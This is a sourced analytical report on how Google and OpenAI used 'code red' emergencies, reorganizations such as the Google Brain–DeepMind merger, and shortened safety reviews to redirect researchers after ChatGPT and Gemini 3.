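# Code reds and AI reorganizations at Google, Meta and OpenAI: how fast companies redirected their researchers

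## What a code red is, and how to tell whether researchers were redirected

In December 2022 Google's management declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had released on 30 November, and reassigned teams to build competing products. On 1 December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red under pressure from Google's new model, Gemini 3. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) treats the second code red as a reversal of the first.

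A code red is an emergency that a company's leaders declare to put one goal above other work, and it lets managers pull staff from other projects. OpenAI's executives describe it similarly. Fidji Simo, then head of the company's applications business, called it a signal to marshal resources in one area and define what can wait (Fortune, 2025). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told Bloomberg that the company declares one when it wants a "focusing effort on one particular topic" (*OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says*). Brad Lightcap, then chief operating officer, called it "a way of forcing company focus" (Nolan, 2025).

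All of these describe what the leadership wants. It is much harder for outsiders to tell whether researchers then change what they work on (redirection). A company can also change its teams and reporting lines (reorganization) without redirecting anyone.

### Google's code yellow

Google used the term "code yellow" before the AI race. Steven Levy's history of the company, *In the Plex* (2011), traces the term to a yellow tank top that belonged to Wayne Rosing, an engineering director. ArnoldIT's *Modern Management Revealed and It Is Jaundiced with a Sickly Yellowish Cast* (2024) reprints a reader's quotation of the passage. The leader who received the shirt could make anyone at Google drop their current project, and often moved people from their offices into a shared conference room until the emergency was over.

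In an early example, Urs Hoelzle, who ran Google's infrastructure, recalled that when Google's services began to slow down, the company called a code yellow and directed engineers and product managers on major product teams to stop their work and make things faster. By 2012 Google also had a higher grade, code red. A Google insider told readers of Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Code Red* (2012) that it meant "all hands on deck", whereas in a code yellow people could still go home and sleep.

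The best-documented case dates from February 2019, because the US Justice Department obtained Google's internal email for its antitrust suit over web search and showed it at trial in 2023. The exhibits include the order, Fisher and Dischler's *CONFIDENTIAL*. On 5 February Jerry Dischler, an advertising executive, wrote to about ten colleagues and a mailing list that he and another executive were calling a code yellow for search revenue, "starting today". He gave three causes: people were making fewer searches than Google had forecast, particularly on desktop computers; new features meant to raise revenue were running slightly later than the year before; and certain advertisers and industries were spending less. He asked Ben Gomes, the head of Search, and Darin Fisher of the Chrome browser team to name one person to run an urgent analysis of the shortfall in searches. Named leads took the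 other two problems, and a core team would meet every Monday, Wednesday and Friday.

Dischler also set exit criteria, the conditions a team must meet before its emergency ends and its staff return. The code yellow would end once revenue had matched the forecast for at least a week and the group expected to hit its targets for new launches.

As documented, this is much milder than Levy's story. Rather than tapping anyone on the shoulder, Dischler made a request to two managers who did not report to him, at a company that deliberately kept Search separate from advertising, and one of them had reservations. *Getting ridiculous* (2023), a thread between Gomes, Fox and Thakur, shows the managers of Search arguing that week over how far to go along with the revenue push. Shashi Thakur wrote that he did not feel equipped to answer all the growth requests at once. Twelve hours after the declaration,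 Nick Fox wondered whether such requests were now just part of the job. The next morning Gomes said his team could help find out why searches had fallen off but should not help with lost revenue.

Google reassigned engineers from Search and Chrome to study the slowdown for seven weeks, according to The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023), a Bloomberg report from the trial. Dischler's order had asked for an owner. Both can be true, since an owner needs helpers, but neither the order nor the report gives the number of people who changed work.

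The Star puts the end of the emergency in mid-March, while Where's Your Ed At's *The Man Who Killed Google Search* gives 22 March, when Darshan Kantak, who led the effort, declared it over. The later date fits a seven-week emergency better. Prabhakar Raghavan, then head of advertising, credited "heroic" engineering on the revenue side and complained that the weakness in searches continued "without mitigation". The exit criteria concerned revenue and launches, so the emergency could end before anyone solved the problem that the Search and Chrome engineers had been studying.

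Other companies have since copied the practice and written rules for it. The Engineering Manager's *Code Yellow, Code Red*, by a manager who ran a code yellow at the software company Provet, recommends measurable exit criteria, an end date within a quarter, and an explicit statement of who may pull people in. It reserves code red for threats to the company's existence, with ordinary work fully paused for days or at most weeks. OpenAI uses the term more loosely. According to Windows Central, Altman described past code reds there as "six- or eight-week things", about as long as Google's code yellow of 2019. Fortune (2025) reported that he expected one or two a year "for a long time". Two eight-week code reds would take up nearly a third of the year, and would start to look like an ordinary way of setting priorities.

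### Four things a company can move

A company in a hurry can change what people work on, who they report to, and how it divides compute and headcount among teams. Announcements tend to describe all of these changes with words such as "resources". Simo's statement that OpenAI had "an increase in resources focused on ChatGPT in general" would be true even if no researchers had changed projects and the ChatGPT team had only received more computer chips.

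Redirection is a change in people's tasks, which can happen without a change to the organization chart. In 2019, for example, the engineers who studied the missing searches came from teams that Gomes and Fisher continued to run. A move is a temporary transfer when the new task has an agreed end and the person is expected to go back.

Reporting lines are the easiest to see from outside, because companies announce new bosses, but they are weak evidence of what researchers are working on. A researcher whose laboratory merges with another may keep running the same experiment under a different vice-president. A group's place on the organization chart can even mislead. Quartz noted in *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise* that the group behind Sora, OpenAI's video generator and one of its most visible products, sat inside the research division.

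Compute is the processing power that a company allots to training models, running them and testing research ideas. Most AI research consists of experiments that need a lot of it, so management can end a project by taking away its chips, without ordering anyone to stop. Researchers also sometimes receive a new assignment before they have the compute to carry it out. Quartz reported that former OpenAI employees described a period in which compute shifted unpredictably between teams. An outsider who watched only job titles would have missed those shifts.

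Headcount changes through hiring and layoffs. A company can double its staff on a product without moving one existing researcher, and it can close a line of work by dismissing the people doing it. This kind of change is slow and doesn't require a code yellow, but it may matter more than any emergency. In an unsent draft reply to Raghavan, Gomes wrote that most of the headcount for Search had gone into growth-oriented projects and that he worried about underinvestment in research.

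Output on the new goal can also rise because staff keep their old projects and work evenings on the new one, in which case nobody has really been redirected. It therefore helps to look for work that stopped. If a project misses its date or closes, and its people turn up elsewhere, that is decent evidence of redirection. The Engineering Manager calls the opposite case "performative escalation", in which there are war rooms and dashboards but the work is the same as before.

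### Who does the work, and at which stage of training

"Researcher" covers several jobs, and people in one can't easily switch to another. Researchers in the narrow sense devise methods and design experiments. Research engineers build and run the software that trains models across thousands of chips, though in practice these two jobs overlap heavily. Product engineers turn finished models into products such as apps or search features. Trust and safety staff write and enforce the rules against abuse of a company's products. Alignment researchers try to make models do what their developers and users intend.

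Alignment is one part of safety work, which aims to prevent harm from AI models and also includes safeguards against misuse and the evaluation of dangerous abilities. Security is a related field with its own specialists, who protect a company's systems, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from intruders, insiders and the company's own AI agents. Capabilities work is research and engineering meant to make models more capable or useful. A code red over a rival's product moves people towards capabilities work or product engineering.

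These differences matter when reading a headline about reassigned teams, because "reassigned" can describe both small and large changes in someone's work. Li's *Google at 'code red' over ChatGPT as teams reassigned* summarizes a New York Times report that, under the 2022 order, Google drew on its research and Trust and Safety departments, among others, to develop and release AI products. A trust and safety specialist might have checked a prototype for toxic output, which is close to the old job, while a researcher might have abandoned a multi-year project.

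A move also takes effect sooner at some stages of a model's development than at others. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns from a mass of text and other data, often over months. Developers then show it examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards it for doing tasks well in practice environments. After that, they test the model and put it into a product. Somebody who joins a pretraining team halfway through a run can do little for that model, because the main decisions about its design and data were made before the run began. Somebody who joins the product team may produce results within weeks. Everyone who moves also needs ramp-up time, the weeks or months before they are as productive in the new work as they were in the old. Ramp-up is presumably shortest when the two kinds of work are similar.

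### Four intervals

The speed of a company's reaction breaks down into four intervals. One precedes the order and the other three all start from it.

- **From the rival's release to the order.** This measures how fast the leadership noticed and decided. OpenAI's order of 2025 came about two weeks after Gemini 3.
- **From the order to the first transfers.** This is the interval that bears most directly on redirection, and usually the hardest to date, because companies seldom announce the day on which someone starts a new task.
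- **From the order to the first product.** The product here is the first one that the company presents as its response.
- **From the order to a model that matches the best.** This ends when the company has a model roughly level with the strongest rival on public benchmarks or in users' comparisons.

The two later intervals are easy to misread because a product that appears soon after an order was often nearly finished when the order came. Goldman reported that in the memo declaring OpenAI's code red, Altman promised a new reasoning model for the following week. Newly transferred researchers could not have trained it in that time, so the code red did not produce the model, though it may have sped up the release or improved the product around it.

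The time a company takes to match a rival's model has the opposite weakness, because it is long enough for new hires, new chips and laboratory mergers to affect the result, and the rival keeps improving in the meantime. Catching up quickly therefore does not prove that redirection worked. A delay may reflect the length of a pretraining run more than staff reluctance. Whether the models match also depends on the test used. Altman based his claim that the new model beat Gemini 3 on OpenAI's internal evaluations.

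### What the evidence consists of

Most of what outsiders know about AI code reds comes from leaks. OpenAI's 2025 order became public through an internal memo obtained by the technology publication The Information, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) relied on anonymous sources. A leaked memo is good evidence of what the leadership ordered and when. Altman's memo called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and for delays to advertising and to autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). Anonymous employees can describe what staff did the week after, which a memo cannot show, but each sees a small part of a large company, and a reader cannot check how typical they are.

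Company posts and later interviews attribute claims to named people, but those people have an interest in how the episode looks. In the weeks after the memo, OpenAI's executives presented the code red as routine. Lightcap said that many businesses do the same, and Altman played down the stakes. They may well be right, since Fortune's sources described the office as focused and not panicked. But a company preparing to raise a great deal of money has reason to sound calm even if its staff are worried.

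The well-known code reds may also be unrepresentative, because they are the ones that leaked or that executives chose to discuss. Altman mentioned an earlier code red in 2025, over the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Chen confirmed that there had been previous ones, but outsiders don't know how many were never disclosed. Orders that changed little are perhaps the least likely to reach a reporter.

The 2019 exhibits are better evidence than almost anything available on the AI cases. The people who wrote them were writing to colleagues at the time and had been told to keep the matter within the core team. The exhibits record hesitation and bargaining that no press release would include, but they do not give the number of engineers who moved.

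To show convincingly that a company redirected its researchers, we would need to know how many staff of each type changed projects after the order, when they moved, and roughly how many went back. Google and OpenAI do not appear to have published such counts for the emergencies of 2022 and 2025. Li's summary names departments, and the reports of Altman's memo name delayed projects, so any estimate of how many researchers changed work has to rely on indirect evidence.

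## Google's code red of December 2022

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google already had a chatbot that could compete with it. Google had announced LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) in May 2021, according to the World Economic Forum's *Google just revealed its long-awaited ChatGPT rival* (2023), and had let a small number of people try it. It had announced an earlier chatbot, Meena, in 2020 and then judged it too risky to release, three people told the New York Times for an April 2023 article that also appears in Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Google had the research but lacked a finished product and the willingness to release one, and a company can decide to release something much faster than it can develop a new model.

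### The order, and who gave it

Less than two weeks after ChatGPT came out, Google's Advanced Technology Review Council met to discuss the company's AI plans. The panel of executives included Jeff Dean, who ran research and AI, and Kent Walker, the chief legal officer. The timing comes from an internal slide presentation that the New York Times described in a January 2023 article, which the Khaleej Times reprinted.

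Jen Gennai, who directed the group that checked products against Google's AI principles, attended a council meeting after ChatGPT's release, possibly the same one. She later told her staff that Walker had called AI "the company priority", asked the executives for their concerns and urged them to "get in line". Walker had also told them that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, was pushing hard to release Google's AI. Communications Today's article draws on a recording of her remarks.

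Google employees also raised concerns about ChatGPT at a company-wide meeting in mid-December, according to *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance* (Hemmadi, 2022), a news briefing of 21 December. The New York Times had reported the code red by that day.

Grant and Metz, who had obtained a memo and an audio recording, reported in the Times that Pichai had taken part in a series of meetings on AI strategy and had "upended the work of numerous groups". Google reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help build and release new AI products until its developer conference, I/O, in May. It also told employees to build image generators like OpenAI's DALL-E.

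This was nominally a temporary transfer of about five months. It had an end date but no publicly known exit criteria like those Dischler had set for the code yellow of 2019. It is unclear whether the teams returned to their old work after the conference.

It is also unclear who declared the emergency. Grant and Metz attribute it to Google's management, while the January Times article attributes it to Pichai himself. In a March 2023 interview summarized by Search Engine Journal, Pichai laughed and said that he had not issued a code red, but that other people had probably sent emails saying there was one. That is plausible, since the code yellow of 2019 came from an advertising executive's email. Although he disputed the label, he confirmed in the same interview that he was encouraging teams to move urgently on large language models (the kind of model behind ChatGPT), which fits what Grant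 and Metz learned from the memo and the recording.

The order included Trust and Safety staff for good reason. Chatbots can produce toxic language and false statements, so a company about to release several of them needs more people who understand abuse. But a specialist who spends five months on new AI products has less time for abuse on the products that billions of people already use. Someone assigned to help release a product by May might also find it harder to argue that the product should wait. Grant and Metz do not describe what the Trust and Safety staff did in their new assignments, so we can't tell to what extent either problem occurred.

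### Who changed work, and from what

The best evidence of redirection concerns the LaMDA team. Around the end of January 2023, CNBC reported on an internal memo that asked the team to prioritize a response to ChatGPT. International Business Times quotes the memo as saying, "In the short term, it takes precedence over other projects," and reports that some employees had stopped attending certain unrelated meetings. Fortune (2023) reported on 1 February that when the Associated Press asked about the memo, Google declined to confirm that it was planning a public chatbot. But Engadget's *Google's experimental ChatGPT rivals include a search bot* reports that employees were already testing one under the name "Apprentice Bard".

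Google redirected these researchers without reorganizing them. The people who had built a dialogue model stopped other projects to turn it into a product. This is about the easiest kind of redirection, because they already knew the system and must have needed almost no time to ramp up. The memo may be some weeks older than CNBC's report of it, and its wording doesn't show which projects the team put aside.

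Changes at Google Assistant, the company's voice assistant, came later, in late March, about a week after Bard opened to the public. Sissie Hsiao, who ran the Assistant unit, told employees in a memo that its engineering vice president was moving to Bard and that another long-serving executive was leaving. Gizmodo's *Google Shuffles Assistant Leadership to Focus on Bard AI* describes the memo, which CNBC had obtained. The new leadership cannot have contributed much to a product that was already out, but Hsiao had co-signed the post that opened Bard to the public, so the Assistant unit's management was involved before the reshuffle. Search Engine Journal took the memo as a sign that the code red was continuing, and noted earlier reports that Google had been reallocating staff from various departments to Bard. Neither article says how many ordinary engineers moved to Bard with the vice president.

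Area 120 was a Google incubator where selected employees worked full-time on small experimental products. Google turned it towards AI mostly by cutting staff rather than transferring them. In September 2022, more than two months before ChatGPT's release, Google cut the incubator from 14 projects to seven, halved its staff and directed what remained towards "AI-first" projects, 9to5Google reported. The affected employees had until the end of January to find another job at Google.

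The second cut came on 20 January 2023, when Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced about 12,000 layoffs. Google kept three of the incubator's projects and laid off virtually everyone there who didn't work on them, according to two people who spoke to Bloomberg (2023). Android Police lists a video dubbing tool and a privacy compliance aid among the surviving projects. The head of Google Labs wrote to the staff that the lab would now concentrate on applications of AI. Pichai told employees that the layoffs as a whole were meant to align people and roles with the company's highest priorities. The cuts freed money and headcount for AI but did not move the incubator's engineers to AI work, and the first cut was unrelated to the code red.

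In February Pichai asked employees across the company to spend two to four hours each testing Bard, according to *Google CEO Asks for Help With AI Chatbot Bard in Leaked Memo* (Torres, 2023). Google had well over 100,000 employees, so even a modest response would have given the Bard team far more test conversations than it could have produced itself. Counting these employees as redirected would be misleading, because nobody had to drop a project for half a day of testing.

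The emergency also brought back Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had given up their daily roles in 2019 and had spent little time at the company since. They held several meetings with executives in December at Pichai's invitation. Two people with knowledge of the meetings told the Times that the founders reviewed the AI product strategy, approved plans and pitched ideas for adding chatbot features to the search engine. The main effect was probably that managers found requests much harder to refuse. They could hesitate over Dischler's request in 2019, but a request in December 2022 had the backing of the chief executive and both founders.

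### Bard, from announcement to release

Pichai announced Bard on 6 February 2023 in Google's blog post *An important next step on our AI journey*. He opened it to "trusted testers" that day and promised a public release in the coming weeks. Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened* points out that Microsoft had planned to unveil a version of Bing with ChatGPT's technology on 7 February. That event seems a likelier reason for the date of Google's announcement than the state of the product. Observers had expected Google to wait until May, according to ITPro's *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered*. John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, said soon afterwards that Google had hesitated because it did not think the technology was "really ready for a product yet".

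In his post announcing Bard, Pichai suggested using it to explain discoveries by NASA's James Webb Space Telescope to a nine-year-old. In a public demonstration that was part of the announcement, Bard's answer included the false statement that this telescope had taken the first image of an exoplanet (a planet outside the solar system). The Very Large Telescope in Chile had done so years before. Fortune (2023) mentioned the mistake in April, when Pichai told a television interviewer that nobody in the field had solved the problem of models making things up.

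He was right about that, and a few more months of work would not have made Bard reliable. But someone checking one answer in promotional material could have caught the mistake in minutes, so the mistake is better evidence of haste than of a weak model. A researcher quoted by RMIT University called the announcement a "knee jerk response".

Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March, but only to people in the United States and Britain who signed up. In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Hsiao and Collins (2023) called it an early experiment and deliberately showed it getting a houseplant's scientific name wrong. They had also limited the length of conversations as a guardrail. Pichai warned that "things will go wrong" (Prakash, 2023, *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes*).

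The exact date of the order is unknown, but it must have come between ChatGPT's release and the Times report of 21 December. Google therefore announced Bard 47 to 68 days after the order and released it 90 to 111 days after. That is quick for a company of Google's size, especially one that had kept its chatbots from the general public for more than two years.

These figures do not measure how long Google took to redirect its research, because launching Bard did not require Google to pretrain a new frontier model after December. Bard ran on what Hsiao and Collins describe as a "lightweight and optimized version of LaMDA", which Google chose because it needed much less computing power and could serve more users. Google still had to adapt the model, connect it to information from the web, build an interface, add guardrails and test the result. Some of this was work for researchers, especially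 getting acceptable answers out of a smaller model, but most of it was product engineering.

The order may have saved as much time by removing obstacles as by adding people. Before the code red, engineers could struggle to get access to Google's most advanced models, according to a former employee cited in Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report. Some engineers tested ideas on other companies' models before looking for a way through Google's bureaucracy. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on Google's chatbots until 2020, told Bloomberg that he saw "some positive changes" from the code red.

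Bard was weaker than its rivals, and users mostly preferred ChatGPT and GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. Pichai attributed the gap to the choice of the small model and compared Bard to a "souped-up Civic" racing against sports cars, The Decoder reported. He also said that Google had deliberately not yet connected Bard to its most capable models. Bard is therefore poor evidence of whether the code red changed Google's research. The code red may well have set researchers to work on models that appeared much later, and a chatbot built on LaMDA would not reflect that work.

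### Shorter reviews

Besides Trust and Safety, two other groups at Google dealt with the risks of new AI. Gennai's Responsible Innovation group reviewed projects, and a responsible AI team under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, studied the ethics of AI. According to Google's published outline of the ordinary review, any team can ask for advice. Reviewers weigh a technology's likely benefits and harms, compare it with earlier cases, consult internal experts and then decide whether Google should pursue it. A council of senior executives makes decisions that could affect several products. Two employees told Bloomberg that even before the code red, reviews of products and features were almost entirely voluntary, except for research papers, Google's cloud business and a few sensitive subjects such as biometrics.

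The slide presentation that the Times described in January shows how Google planned to speed this up. Under a fast-track process called the "Green Lane", the staff who check that technology is fair and ethical were to approve AI projects more quickly. Google would also look for ways to let the teams developing AI conduct their own reviews, and would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take. Its priorities for the planned demonstration of a search engine with chatbot features were factual accuracy, safety and the removal of misinformation. For other products, Google set a lower standard and aimed to curb problems such as hate and toxicity, without promising to prevent them.

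Google made these plans and was about to shorten its reviews even though it knew its tools for detecting harmful content were weak. Its own analysis had found that they did worse than OpenAI's at identifying hateful, toxic, sexual and violent material. The comparison relied on figures that OpenAI had reported about itself, so the real gap may have been smaller.

Gennai gave her group a similar message in December. Google scored products' readiness for release in several categories. Engineers still had to reach 100 percent in some, such as child safety, but Gennai suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders also expected the public to be more forgiving if the company called its new products experiments.

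Bard was a test of the new approach. One employee who tried it before release called it "a pathological liar". Another reported that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee posted a plea not to launch Bard on an internal message group. Nearly 7,000 people saw the post, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or plainly wrong.

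In March two reviewers on Gennai's team recommended blocking the release. People familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai removed the recommendation from the document and played down the severity of the risks. Gennai replied that reviewers were not supposed to say whether an experiment should go ahead, and that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and listed further risks. She told Bloomberg that she then passed the analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business, who decided that a limited experimental launch was appropriate, with disclaimers and more guardrails.

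The two versions conflict on whether Gennai made the document milder, but in both, her reviewers thought Bard was not ready and other people made the decision. Google's outline of the ordinary process includes a council of executives, so escalation was not in itself irregular. Telling reviewers that they may list risks but not recommend against a launch is a bigger change, because under the same outline reviewers decide whether to pursue a project. If Gennai's description of the rules is accurate, the label "experiment" was enough to take that decision away from them.

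Bloomberg based its report on accounts from 18 current and former workers and on internal documents. Staff responsible for the safety and ethics of new products said they had been told not to get in the way of the AI tools in development or try to kill them. The responsible AI team, which Croak had pledged in 2021 to double in size, lost at least three members in the January layoffs, including its head of governance and programs. Google kept the teams building AI features separate, which made it hard for ordinary employees to see the overall effort. It also tightened the rules on internal forums where staff had once voiced doubts.

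Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams that apply its AI principles. Some employees said that the safety checks had been sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. The workers who talked to Bloomberg may have been unhappier than most, and several had left after earlier disputes, but other evidence supports the main points of their account. The fast track and the lower bar also appear in the slides, and Gennai confirmed that executives made the decision on Bard.

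Unlike the change at the LaMDA team, shortening reviews didn't require Google to train anyone or wait for a model, so the company could do it within days. Shorter reviews may account for much of the time Google saved between December and March, although nobody outside the company can say how many weeks a full review would have added.

### I/O, May 2023

Google had set its I/O conference as the deadline for the reassigned teams. The January presentation listed more than 20 products Google planned to unveil during 2023, several of them at the conference, including an image generator, a tool for building Android apps and a third version of AI Test Kitchen, an app for trying out prototypes. The review council had reviewed plans for some of these less than two weeks after ChatGPT appeared. That is very early for products to have originated in the code red, which suggests that the transferred staff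 were largely helping to finish projects that others had started.

By May, Bard could write code and handle images. Fortune (2023) found the new features useful but "fairly incremental", mostly enough to keep pace with Microsoft and other competitors. It considered Google's plans for search potentially far more important, but said Google was far more cautious about them because search brought in about 80 percent of its revenue. Grant and Metz had explained in December that a chatbot that answers a question directly gives the user less reason to click on an advertisement. The code red had made Google much more willing to release a separate chatbot, but five months later the company was still wary of changing search, which ChatGPT threatened. In April it had also announced a slower and larger change, the merger of its two main AI laboratories.

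## The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind, and the reshuffles that followed

On 20 April 2023, Google announced that Google Brain and DeepMind would merge into a single unit, Google DeepMind. The announcement came 120 to 141 days after the code red. Google had built Bard on an existing model, but it needed a much better one to catch up with GPT-4, and the two laboratories were working separately.

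### Two laboratories with one owner

Google Brain belonged to Google Research, which Jeff Dean ran from California. DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind* (Smith, 2023) reports that DeepMind then operated largely independently, with Google's money and hardware. Its best-known systems were AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

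Brain was closer to Google's products than DeepMind was. Google Research had invented the transformer, the design behind both ChatGPT and Bard. People at Google typically saw DeepMind as a group whose ideas might have no direct use in the company's products, according to *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023), a Bloomberg report from the day of the merger. Until 2023 Alphabet listed DeepMind in its accounts under "Other Bets", a category for investments with less immediate impact.

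The two labs were also managed differently. *Google*, from the newsletter 94040, quotes a WIRED article in which a former senior engineer recalled that Dean "let people do their thing", whereas DeepMind under chief executive Demis Hassabis "felt like an army". A former DeepMind employee told Smith that the company "bought academia", hiring professors and graduates on the premise, early on, that they would only do research. Both descriptions can be true, because a lab can be free of commercial pressure and still organize its staff tightly around a goal such as beating a Go champion. DeepMind's staff may therefore have been used to large joint projects, even if they had never had to build a product.

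By early 2023 both laboratories were building general-purpose models. Dean helped steer Brain's PaLM models and its Pathways project, which explored using one model for many tasks, while Oriol Vinyals led similar efforts at DeepMind. Dean recalled in a 2026 interview that he wrote a half-page memo calling it silly to split Google's best ideas and its compute between teams that barely collaborated. The edited transcript of the interview, The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, attributes the same joke to two different people, so it is more reliable for the general story than for who said a particular line.

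Hassabis gave the same reason in an interview with Fortune, saying that even Google "didn't have enough compute" for two frontier projects (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*). Both men had backed the decision and were explaining it after Google had built strong models, so they had reason to describe it favorably. But the argument about compute doesn't depend much on their memories, because two large pretraining runs have to split the available chips, and much of the second run repeats the first.

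### What changed on 20 April

Pichai put Hassabis in charge of the new unit. Dean became Google's chief scientist, reporting to Pichai and serving both Google DeepMind and Google Research. Pichai called this an "elevated role" in *Google DeepMind*, the published version of his and Hassabis's announcement to staff. Two people told Alba and Love that Dean was leaving management and would no longer oversee large teams. Both accounts can be true, because Pichai also asked Dean to lead the most important technical projects, beginning with the series of multimodal models (which handle images, sound and other material as well as text) that became Gemini.

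In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) named the next layer of leaders. Zoubin Ghahramani of Google Brain joined a research leadership team under Koray Kavukcuoglu, a longtime DeepMind researcher. Kavukcuoglu would also lead a new scientific board to oversee the unit's research. Eli Collins, who had co-signed the post that opened Bard to the public, took charge of products. Hassabis wanted to speed up work and simplify decisions.

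Google Research continued under James Manyika and kept its work on algorithms and theory, privacy and security, quantum computing, health, climate and responsible AI. Its responsible-AI teams were therefore outside the unit that would build Google's most capable models, although DeepMind had its own safety and ethics staff.

The merger was a reorganization on the day it was announced, and employees could not yet tell whether their work would change. Hassabis acknowledged that they would have many questions about what the new unit meant for their teams, and he had not yet settled who would sit on the scientific board. Some redirection had probably happened already, though, and some researchers may well have joined the shared Gemini project before they had the same boss. Vinyals believed that work on Gemini began in early 2023, and Hassabis told staff in April that he, Pichai, Dean and Manyika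 had been coordinating their efforts "over recent months".

### How a merger redirects research

With one model programme, Google needed only one set of decisions about design, training data and chip use. People who had been preparing a competing model had to join the common one or work on something else. Google decided who got the chips, so it didn't need to order anyone to stop.

Shared software makes such moves easier because people who already know the tools need less time to become productive. In *Building for our AI future*, an April 2024 note to employees, Pichai wrote that Google had unified its machine-learning infrastructure and developer teams to make faster decisions and allocate compute better. He gave no figures for the time or chips this saved.

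Better general models can also make a specialized project redundant. In 2024 Google DeepMind tackled problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, with a specialized geometry model and a system that translated problems into a formal language for proofs. A year later it used a single Gemini model, which Dean described in a February 2026 interview on the Latent Space podcast as roughly the production version with more computing time per problem. The interviewer recalled a researcher on the 2025 team saying he didn't know the competition's rules and had just trained the models. If that is typical, people who train large models can switch subjects with much less preparation than specialists can, and specialists may have less to do.

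The number of people who changed their work is harder to establish. Gemini's technical reports have very long author lists, but these show only that each person contributed, not when they started, how much of their time they spent or what other work they dropped.

The 2021 AlphaFold2 paper is more useful because it shows what its 29 authors worked on earlier. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of them during the preceding year. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, summarizes that report and says they moved to projects related to Gemini, enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion and Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. This is good evidence of redirection, but the reassignments came more than two years after the merger, and an unknown number of the authors moved to other scientific work rather than Gemini.

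Former staff say priorities began to change much earlier. In November 2023 Sid Jayakumar, who had spent seven years at DeepMind, told Smith that morale was low among some research staff because the work they had joined to do was no longer the priority. A former research scientist had left partly because he doubted that his fundamental research projects would survive. Smith also counted 16 former DeepMind employees who had founded companies within twelve months, up from seven the year before.

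The count is weak evidence of discontent because people who leave are more likely than those who stay to dislike a change, and because investors in 2023 were eager to fund almost any AI startup with a well-known founder. Jayakumar approved of the new direction and said he would have worried more if DeepMind had kept concentrating on open-ended research. His account is more convincing because he had no apparent grievance.

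Even after the merger, teams under some of Google DeepMind's most prominent leaders had unusual freedom in 2026 to pursue research unrelated to training Gemini, three sources told Reuters. CTech published the Reuters report as *Sergey Brin is pushing Google to go all in on Gemini*.

### Stricter rules on publishing

Google began restricting publication before the merger. In February 2023 Dean told his staff to hold off on sharing their work with the outside world, the Washington Post reported, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. He had run his department like a university, and it had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. Under the new policy, researchers could release a paper only after Google had a chance to use the findings in products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, which also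 relies on the Post.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved publication, and one said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces these parts of the article. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers also told the newspaper that the company had held back work that made Google's models look weak and work on the weaknesses of OpenAI's models. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field.

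These rules change researchers' incentives without assigning anyone to Gemini. Academic researchers build their reputations on papers, so an independent project is less attractive if its paper has to wait six months or may never appear. Contributing to Gemini then looks better by comparison, but so does a job elsewhere. The restrictions can also harm safety work by keeping outsiders from learning about faults in models that many people use.

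### From Gemini 1.0 to Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 1.0 in December 2023, less than eight months after the merger and about a year after the code red. If Vinyals is right about when the project began, some of the work on Gemini preceded the merger. Pichai later wrote that combining the laboratories had "helped accelerate" Gemini. That is plausible, but nobody knows how quickly two separate laboratories would have produced a comparable model.

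In April 2024, a year after the merger, Pichai announced that Google would consolidate its model-building teams, some of which were evidently still in Google Research, under Google DeepMind. The move put the compute-intensive work in one place and gave product teams a single point of access to the models. Google Research kept computing systems, foundational machine learning and algorithms, and applied science. Silicon UK's *Google Consolidates DeepMind And AI Research Teams* (2024) notes that Google had also made repeated job cuts over the previous 14 months.

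The responsible-AI teams that had stayed in Google Research after the merger now also moved to Google DeepMind, because Pichai wanted them closer to where Google built and scaled its models. He had recently moved other responsibility teams into the central Trust and Safety group, where, he said, Google was investing more in testing and evaluation.

Working closer to model development should help these teams, because they can find problems during training, while they are still easy to fix. But the teams now belonged to the organization that had to deliver Gemini, and their managers might find it harder to delay a release. In his note, Pichai promised clearer responsibility and standard launch requirements. He did not say how many staff were involved or whether they could block a launch, so it is unclear whether the move increased or reduced their influence.

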